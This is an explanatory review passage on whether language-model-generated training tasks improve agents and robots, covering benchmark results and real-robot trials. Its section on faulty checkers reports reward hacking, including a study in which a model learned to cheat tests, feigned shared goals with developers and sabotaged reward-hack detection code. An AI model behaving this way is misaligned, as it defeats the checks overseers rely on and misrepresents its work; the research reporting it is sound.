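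According to METR's *Quality Assurance*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, required a documented human attempt for most tasks submitted to its now-paused bounty programme. The person had to use the same resources as an AI agent. These tasks were for measuring models, not training them. Even ten-minute human attempts at a million tasks would take more than 160,000 hours, so developers of large training collections could apply this requirement only to a sample.

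## Training experiments: do generated tasks improve agents on held-out tests?

Checks like these can show that a task is sound, but not that practising it makes an agent better at anything else. To test that, researchers need to compare an agent that practised the task with a similar agent that didn't, using a held-out test. The comparison is most informative when people outside the project wrote the test and both agents had the same amount of training.

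### Simulated robots

GenSim trains a robot policy from demonstrations. The policy receives an instruction and an overhead image of the table, then picks where to grasp and where to release. Wang and colleagues trained it on tasks from the original human-written benchmark, then added up to four generated tasks for each original task, or up to eight for a group of them. The generated tasks improved performance on the original tasks by over 50%, especially when the policy had as few as five demonstrations of an original task.

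The researchers expected this, because a policy trained on few demonstrations tends to memorise them, and adding related tasks makes that harder. Extra human-written tasks might have had the same effect. In a separate comparison, pretraining on tasks written by people, GPT-4 or smaller open models led to similar improvements. The main advantage of generated tasks may therefore be that it is easier to produce many of them.

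GenSim's policies also scored about 40% on tasks absent from training (zero-shot transfer), and did better as the number of generated tasks grew. The researchers had picked related tasks for this test. Transfer was much worse in the other direction, with policies trained on all ten human-written tasks succeeding less than 5% of the time on the generated ones.

Eurekaverse had a more demanding test. Liang and colleagues built 20 obstacle courses that GPT-4o never saw, each in ten difficulty levels, with features such as stairs, stepping stones and a balance beam. They compared Eurekaverse's policy with three others: one trained on courses people had designed for an earlier robot, one on randomly placed ramps and boxes, and one, the "oracle", on the test courses themselves.

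The policy trained on random courses didn't improve on the test. The one trained on human-designed courses learned quickly at first but then levelled off. Eurekaverse's final policy reached nearly two more of each course's eight goals than the policy trained on human-designed courses, and came close to the oracle. These results are from three runs.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

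| Training courses | Result on the test courses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's first set only | Worse than the full system |
| The final set only | Worse, probably because a beginner can't learn from courses meant for an expert |
| Courses written to be as varied as possible, without adapting to the robot | Worse |
| Courses that GPT-4o always made harder, without seeing the robot's results | Similar at first, then performance declined |

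Therefore, neither variety alone nor rising difficulty was enough. The last comparison is the most useful because it changes little except the feedback.

The comparison with human-designed courses is less evenly matched. In each of five rounds, Eurekaverse trains eight policies for 2,000 steps each, a total of 80,000 steps. Only 10,000 of those steps trained the final policy and the policies it descends from, and the comparison policies apparently had a similar number. Choosing the best of eight policies five times could explain part of Eurekaverse's lead. But the figures for the human-designed courses leave out the time and trial runs that went into designing them. Liang and colleagues also judged at least one change to their method partly by its evaluation results, so the test may have influenced the system slightly even though GPT-4o never saw it.

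### Language-model agents

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the applications in Agent World Model. They tested the models on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools for work such as financial analysis.

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks aimed at an agent's weaknesses. The agent first attempts tasks in the environment where it needs to improve. In one failed attempt, a customer asked for two cancellations and a change to a third booking, but the agent cancelled one booking and said goodbye. A language model then compares the successes with the failures and lists the capabilities the agent lacks. The model keeps a capability if its absence affects at least 10% of the failures and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes.

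Another model writes an environment for each weakness, with the same kinds of tools but new customers and records. The agent trains in each environment separately, producing one adapter (a small set of extra weights) per weakness. Another component learns to choose the right adapter as the agent works.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing environment and its checker but has a language model write code that changes the conditions around them. In a household simulation where the agent must put a clean mug on a desk, for example, the code can hide the mug in a drawer, cut short the description of the room or block a shortcut. The model studies the agent's attempts, writes a change to target a weakness, and keeps it only if new attempts show that the task is still possible and useful for training. This avoids the risk that the model will write a bad checker, though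 the method still depends on the original one.

| System | Base model | Training set | Test | Comparison score | Score with generated tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | Qwen3-8B | 526 generated applications | BFCLv3 | 53.83 | 65.94 | 12.1 |
| | | | τ²-bench | 26.44 | 33.45 | 7.0 |
| | | | MCP-Universe | 6.70 | 11.17 | 4.5 |
| TRACE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Four targeted environments | τ²-bench, airline and retail | 32.9 | 48.2 | 15.3 |
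| | | Three targeted environments | SWE-bench Verified | 26.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| EnvHarness, written advice | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Reshaped ALFWorld | ALFWorld, unfamiliar kinds of task | 61.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| EnvHarness, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B-base | Reshaped ALFWorld | ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | 81.4 | 87.9 | 6.5 |
| | | | ALFWorld, unfamiliar kinds of task | 89.6 | 88.8 | −0.8 |

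The comparison scores for Agent World Model and TRACE come from the untrained base model. For EnvHarness, they come from the same model after learning from the original environments, which is a harder standard to beat.

In EnvHarness's best-known result, a gain of 9.0 points, a program turned the agent's attempts into written advice that the agent received during the test. The model's weights did not change. With reinforcement learning, the reshaped environments helped on familiar kinds of task but not on unfamiliar ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 49.9% to 52.6% with written advice from the reshaped environments, but scores in both conditions varied by more than two points between runs, so this gain could be chance.

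TRACE's gain was also smaller with a stronger model. Qwen3.6-27B went from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

### What else could explain the gains

A higher overall score doesn't show what the agent learned. Agent World Model's overall score on BFCLv3 is the average of three categories. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 20.9 and 14.4 points in the two categories of mostly single function calls, but by only 1.1 points in multi-step exchanges, the category most like the training tasks. Training also gave a penalty of −1 for any badly formatted tool call, so much of the gain may come from learning to format calls correctly, which is a real improvement but much simpler than learning to complete long tasks.

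The training method mattered as much as the environments. Wang and colleagues normally show the agent only the most recent part of its history, both in training and in testing. When they used the full history for both, training the 4-billion-parameter model in the same generated environments brought almost no benefit. It scored 55.4 on BFCLv3 and 15.9 on τ²-bench, compared with 54.9 and 15.8 for the untrained model.

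The results depended on the number of environments. Training on 10 applications made the 4-billion-parameter model much worse, probably because it overfit to them. Training on 100 improved it greatly, and training on 526 improved it further. This is good evidence that the variety of applications contributed to the improvement.

TRACE diagnosed the agent's weaknesses from failures on τ²-bench itself, so its τ²-bench result doesn't come from a true held-out test. For SWE-bench Verified, it used a separate collection of tasks, and the agent improved nearly as much. Kang and colleagues also took the agent trained for τ²-bench and tested it on ToolSandBox, another tool-use benchmark. It earned a perfect score on 20 of 129 scenarios, one more than the untrained agent, and its average score rose from 0.41 to 0.48. When TRACE diagnosed failures on ToolSandBox directly, the agent earned 26 perfect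 scores. Targeted tasks seem to help mainly with the work they target, which is what TRACE is designed for.

TRACE's lead over Agent World Model comes more from using separate adapters than from its tasks. Under matched training budgets, the same base model scored 38.4% on τ²-bench after training on Agent World Model's environments and 40.9% after training one adapter on all of TRACE's environments, a difference of about four tasks out of 164. Separate adapters raised TRACE's score to 48.2%. The targeted tasks also contributed to this last gain, because separate adapters require tasks that are already sorted by weakness.

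Gains from extra computing time can also be mistaken for gains from better tasks. Kang and colleagues therefore gave the comparison methods the same budget as TRACE. With that budget, reinforcement learning directly on τ²-bench reached only 37.8%, so more practice alone doesn't explain TRACE's result. EnvHarness's comparisons use the same number of environments for each method, but its designer also needs extra attempts by the agent to diagnose weaknesses and test each change. Matching the number of environments doesn't account for those attempts.

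A stronger model that writes the tasks may pass on some of its skill. This is a serious problem when the learner copies the stronger model's demonstrations, as in Simia. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the environments and helped judge the attempts, but the learner saw none of its solutions. When GPT-5 also simulated the tools' replies, the learner read far more of its text but did worse than with the coded applications on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. Exposure to GPT-5's writing therefore can't be the main cause of the gains, although its verdicts still gave the learner information about what good work looks like. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments with written advice by using the same model as designer and agent.

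### What faulty checkers do to the learner

In Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues tested the checker's influence directly by training agents with three different checkers. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.9 on BFCLv3. Training lowered its score to 51.9 when the checker was a language model that read only the record of the attempt. Training raised the score to 55.7 with a checker made only of code, and to 64.5 with the two combined.

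Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when random errors should have this effect. With r and f again standing for the shares of real successes and of failures that a checker passes, let

J = r − f.

If p is the agent's probability of failing, their simplified model of training gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every other factor is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, failures become rarer, and errors only slow this down. At zero the agent learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted verdicts, and its accuracy on other problems changed direction where the theory predicted.

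This result makes the earlier phone-task example less alarming. J is about 0.68 for the generated scripts in that example. When the agent succeeds in only 10% of attempts, most rewards go to failures, but a success still earns 0.61 more than the average attempt and a failure earns 0.07 less. If the scripts' errors were random, the agent would still learn, but more slowly.

Experiments broadly agree, with exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still above zero. False passes also did more harm than false fails at the same value of J.

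Errors that an agent can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The agent's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an agent trained with a correct checker. When the trick worked only half the time, the agent didn't adopt it because the advantage was too small. An agent might still adopt an unreliable trick on tasks it can rarely solve otherwise.

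Natural flaws have had similar effects. One language-model judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and after an agent was trained against it, 94% of the agent's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Other flaws are less destructive but make progress look better than it is. With incomplete software tests, one agent's training reward rose by an extra 8.4 points while its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. These studies mostly use mathematics and short programs, but the earlier experiment with repaired websites also suggests that agents learn more in sounder environments.

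The harm can extend beyond the task. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes an experiment with coding environments that the company had used to train its models. The researchers used specially written documents or prompts to teach a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments where such cheats worked. One cheat was to end the test program early with a signal that normally means success.

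The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the training tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests improved its behaviour in conversations, but the problems remained when it worked as an agent.

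Preventing the cheating avoided these effects, and more varied safety training also helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped too, apparently because the model then didn't learn to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. The researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the cheats, so the experiment shows that faulty checkers can cause these effects but doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers also didn't compare environments written by people with those written by language models.

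### Results that nobody publishes

Researchers are more likely to publish a method that worked. Suppose 20 teams each test a kind of generated task that has no effect, and chance alone gives their measured gains a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the 20 results will be a gain of about 3.7 points. If only that team publishes, readers will see a modest success. Several of the smaller gains reported in this field could have arisen this way, but chance is a much less likely explanation for gains of 12 or 15 points.

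Tests by other groups are a partial check on the results developers report. Kang and colleagues, who had no incentive to make Agent World Model look good, used it as a comparison and found that it raised their base model's score on τ²-bench from 32.9% to 38.4%. This 5.5-point gain is close to the 7-point gain Agent World Model's developers reported for a smaller model.

Other generated environments did less well in tests by a competing group. Huang and colleagues tested written advice drawn from GenEnv and from the recreated websites described earlier. Agents averaged 62.6% on ALFWorld with GenEnv's advice, compared with 62.4% with advice from the original environments. On WebArena, the figures were 39.6% with advice from the recreated websites and 38.5% with advice from the originals. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. However, the developers designed these environments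 for training a model's weights, so the environments might do better when used that way.

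## Trials on real robots

The held-out tests for GenSim and Eurekaverse ran in simulators, where a policy can do well by relying on errors in the simulated physics. A trial on a physical robot is a more independent check, because the task generator created neither the world nor the success condition, and a person can see whether the robot did the task. In *AnyTask*, for example, one of the agents that produced demonstrations learned to push objects to their destination instead of picking them up and placing them there. The simulated reward allowed this, but a person watching would have noticed.

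Trials on real robots are a limited check. People still choose which tasks the robot attempts, and in AnyTask they chose from tasks the generator had produced. A trial also tests the whole training process at once, so if a robot fails after practising 70 generated tasks, researchers can't tell from the failure which tasks were unsound, or whether the camera caused it.

### Differences between a simulator and a robot

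Real surfaces, shadows and lighting don't look like rendered ones. Developers can compensate by varying the colours and lighting at random during training, or by withholding colour altogether. GenSim2 and AnyTask withhold colour by giving their policies a point cloud, which is a set of positions in space measured by depth cameras.

Another difference is that simulators only approximate contact physics, including the friction, weight and motor strength that determine whether a gripper slips or a leg pushes off hard enough. Eurekaverse varies all three during training so that the policy can't depend on exact values.

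Real sensors also introduce errors, but simulated depth readings are exact and immediate unless developers degrade them. Eurekaverse adds noise, blanks out random pixels and delays each depth image by 0.02 seconds. AnyTask adds false points, up to 5% of the point cloud and mostly near the edges of objects, to imitate a common fault of depth cameras.

Finally, some tasks, such as folding a towel in GenSim2, are beyond the simulator altogether.

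### Fine-tuning on a little real data

Wang and colleagues tested GenSim on an XArm-7 robot arm with a suction gripper and an overhead camera. They chose 12 tasks, including stacking blocks, packing spheres and sorting garbage, emphasizing tasks that take several steps. They collected 10 to 25 real examples per task, 205 in total, and expanded these to 665 by relabelling the instructions. They then took policies that had received different kinds of training in simulation, fine-tuned them on the real examples, and gave each policy ten trials per task.

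| Simulated training before fine-tuning | Successes in 120 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 27.5% |
| Human-written tasks | 47 | 39.2% |
| 50 GPT-4 tasks | 56 | 46.7% |
| 70 GPT-4 tasks | 75 | 62.5% |

Without the real examples, a policy trained in simulation failed all 120 trials, so the generated tasks were useful only as preparation for training on real data. They also helped little on sorting garbage and placing bread, two tasks with objects unlike those in the simulation. In 20 trials of these two tasks, the policy trained on 70 tasks succeeded 7 times, compared with 5 for the policy that had no simulated training. The robot typically failed by choosing an object of the wrong colour or by picking or placing imprecisely.

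If the 120 trials were independent, the standard error of GenSim's best success rate would be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.625 × 0.375/120) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 54% to 71%. But trials within a task may not be independent. They share the same objects, camera and real examples, so a badly calibrated camera could spoil all ten. Success also varied widely between tasks, from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Treating each task as a single observation gives a standard error of 7.9 points. That is a better guide to how the policy would do on other tasks of this kind, though the 12 tasks weren't a random sample.

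The comparison between policies is more reliable, because they all attempted the same tasks. The policy trained on 70 generated tasks did better than the one trained on human-written tasks on ten tasks and equally well on the other two. Its average lead was 23.3 points, with a standard error of 4.3 points across tasks. The policy trained on 50 generated tasks led by only 7.5 points, with a standard error of 6.2, so its lead could be due to chance. These standard errors don't account for differences between training runs. Each row of the table seems to come from a single trained policy, and training again might have produced a better or worse one.

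### Jointed objects, with and without real data

Hua and colleagues tested GenSim2 on a Franka arm with eight tasks, such as opening a laptop, closing a safe and closing a drawer. They collected 100 simulated demonstrations of each task, and a person recorded ten real ones by controlling the robot remotely. They ran ten trials of each policy on each task.

| Training data | Successes in 80 trials | Success rate |
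|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 29 | 36.3% |
| Simulated demonstrations only | 34 | 42.5% |
| Both | 46 | 57.5% |

Here, unlike in GenSim, a policy with no real training data worked on the robot. It succeeded in only five more trials than the policy trained on real demonstrations, which could easily be chance. Adding simulated demonstrations to real ones led to 17 more successes in 80 trials, a more convincing improvement, but it didn't help on every task. The robot opened a box in five of ten trials after training on simulated demonstrations alone, in two after training on real ones alone, and in none after training on both.

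AnyTask, published in December 2025, used no real-world training data. It trained a separate policy for each of eight generated tasks, using 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task. The tasks ranged from lifting a banana to opening a drawer and putting a strawberry inside. In 30 trials per task, with the objects in random positions, the policies succeeded 44% of the time on average. If the 240 trials were independent, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points.

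Each of these policies learned only the task the developers tested it on. The trials are good evidence that a generated program and its demonstrations can teach a robot a particular task. They don't test the main argument for generating tasks in large numbers, which is that practising many of them helps with a new one. For the drawer tasks, people also scanned the real drawer with a phone, built the simulated version by hand and gave the planner a ready-made skill for opening it.

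### Obstacle courses on a four-legged robot

Liang and colleagues ran the most direct physical comparison between generated and human-designed environments. They tested two policies on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kilograms and stands 40 centimetres tall. One policy had trained on courses generated by GPT-4o and the other on courses designed by people. Both had trained with the same reward function, random variation in physics and simulated sensor faults. Because the exact shape of the ground isn't available to the real robot, the researchers also transferred each policy's skills to a version that relied on a depth camera.

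The researchers planned ten trials at each difficulty level for boxes, gaps and ramps, with the robot starting from five different distances, and ran ten more on a staircase. The hardest obstacles the robot cleared after training on GPT-4o's courses were boxes over 50 centimetres high, gaps of up to 75 centimetres, a 30-degree ramp and the whole staircase, though it didn't clear them every time. Across obstacles and difficulty levels, it generally succeeded more often than the robot with the other policy.

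The policy from the human-designed courses often overloaded the motors and triggered the robot's power protection. After it damaged the robot on the ramp, Liang and colleagues cancelled its remaining ramp trials, so the comparison there is incomplete. A policy can fall thousands of times in simulation without breaking anything, and a test that counts only the goals reached may not show how much it strains the hardware.

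Part of the difference may come from a mismatch between the human-designed courses and the robot. The people who designed them had worked with a robot of the same weight but with stronger motors, which had a maximum torque of 33.5 newton-metres, compared with the Go1's 23.7. GPT-4o's prompt gave the Go1's dimensions and, when it asked for a harder course, required it to be safe for a real robot. Human designers who had tuned their courses to the Go1 might have done better.

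After training, the researchers also built four new courses, on which the Go1 walked over a soft yoga ball and jumped a gap that widened as the robot approached. GPT-4o's training courses were fixed grids of heights, which can't represent either obstacle, so the policy had learned skills that apply beyond those courses. These runs were demonstrations and have no success rate.

### Strong transfer from human-written tasks

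Simulated training can transfer well to real robots even when no language model invents the tasks. *MolmoB0T* (March 2026) describes MolmoBot, a policy that learned from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real robot data. The researchers tested it in four rooms at two institutions, asking it to put objects such as a mug or a roll of tape into or onto other objects. A trial failed if the robot ran out of time or moved dangerously. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, a leading open policy that had learned from over 10,000 hours of real-robot data.

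People defined the six types of task in MolmoBot's training collection, including picking up an object, placing it next to another and opening a door, and set the conditions for success. When the robot places an object in a container, for example, the container must support at least half the object's weight. Programs chose the objects and their positions, and scripted planners carried out the demonstrations. The scenes came from a collection that *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes as ranging from handcrafted rooms to procedurally generated houses. A language model wrote object descriptions of at most five words for use in the instructions, a much smaller role than GPT-4 had in GenSim.

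MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 depends partly on camera position. The real recordings used to adapt π0.5 to this robot mostly came from cameras over its left or right shoulder. In the kitchen, where the camera was in a similar position, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 30 trials and MolmoBot in 21. MolmoBot also had more trouble with doors. A version for a mobile robot opened a door in two of nine trials, and five of the nine involved hardware faults.

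The study also tested which features of the simulated data mattered on the real robot, using 30 trials of picking up objects for each setting. More demonstrations improved the results. More kinds of object helped in simulation, but the benefit on the robot soon levelled off. Adding houses without adding demonstrations made little difference. The standard error with 30 trials can reach 9 percentage points, so moderate effects could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the results give little support to the assumption that more varied data always produces a better robot. The researchers suggest that MolmoBot's vision model may already have learned enough about different objects and rooms from ordinary images.

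*SKILL2REAL* (He, Ma and colleagues, October 2026), a newer trial, measures the value of simulated practice separately from the underlying model's ability. A model that reads images and writes code controlled a UR5e arm through short programs. During simulated practice, it built a library of skills in the form of written advice and code templates. A checking agent could see the simulator's hidden state but had to phrase its feedback in terms of what a real robot could observe. The system accepted a new skill only if further simulated trials supported it.

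The researchers then tested the model on four real tasks, including sorting objects and arranging numbers into a correct sum, with 20 trials each. Its average completion rate was 27.5% without the library, 56.25% with skills for single actions, and 78.75% when it also had skills for combining them. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the gain came from the library. The practice tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the trials support using skills written by a language model but didn't test the use of tasks written by one.

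### What earned the transfer

These systems can't be ranked by success rate because they were tested with different robots, objects and tasks. Looking at what varied in each comparison is more useful.

| System | What differed between the policies tested on the robot | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GenSim | The number of simulated tasks and who wrote them | An equal number of human-written tasks |
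| GenSim2 | Simulated demonstrations, real demonstrations or both | Simulated demonstrations of tasks that people programmed |
| Eurekaverse | Who designed the courses, and whether the developers chose among eight policies | Human-designed courses with the same choice among policies |
| AnyTask | No competing policy | Human-written versions of the same tasks |
| MolmoBot | The amount and variety of simulated data | The same training with generated tasks added |

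Eurekaverse comes closest to isolating the effect of the generated environments, because its policies were all prepared for the real world in the same way. However, Liang and colleagues tested the effects of feedback and course variety only in simulation. The result on real robots therefore supports the method as a whole, including its repeated selection of the best policy, but does not show which part made the difference.

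GenSim's comparison between 50 and 70 generated tasks suggests that the additional tasks helped, but they probably also came with more demonstrations. The comparison with human-written tasks has a similar problem. It included only ten of them, and as in the simulated tests, more human-written tasks might have helped just as much.

The simulated demonstrations in GenSim2 clearly helped, but a person could have thought of tasks such as opening a laptop or closing a drawer. The trials measure the value of the pipeline's data, not the value of the model's ideas for tasks.

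The policies' visual input probably mattered too. GenSim's policy used colour images and needed real examples, while the policies in GenSim2 and AnyTask used colourless point clouds with added noise and did not need any. AnyTask reports that imitating sensor faults made its policies more reliable. Liang and colleagues attribute the Go1's ability to ignore chairs and railings beside the stairs to simulated camera noise and practice at recovering from mistakes. These explanations are plausible, but neither paper compares success rates on the robot with and without the noise.

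The form of a policy's actions can also determine whether it transfers. GenSim's policy sets only where to grasp and release, so the researchers could train it with one model of robot arm in simulation and use it with another in reality. In MolmoBot, policies that specified the position of each joint did much better on the real robot than policies that specified changes in position, although the two did about equally well in simulation.

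A direct test of generated tasks would train one policy on them and another on the same number of human-written tasks, with the same sensor noise, real data and number of demonstrations per task. If the policies' true success rates were 55% and 65%, researchers would need about 375 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. GenSim and MolmoBot each had roughly a third as many.
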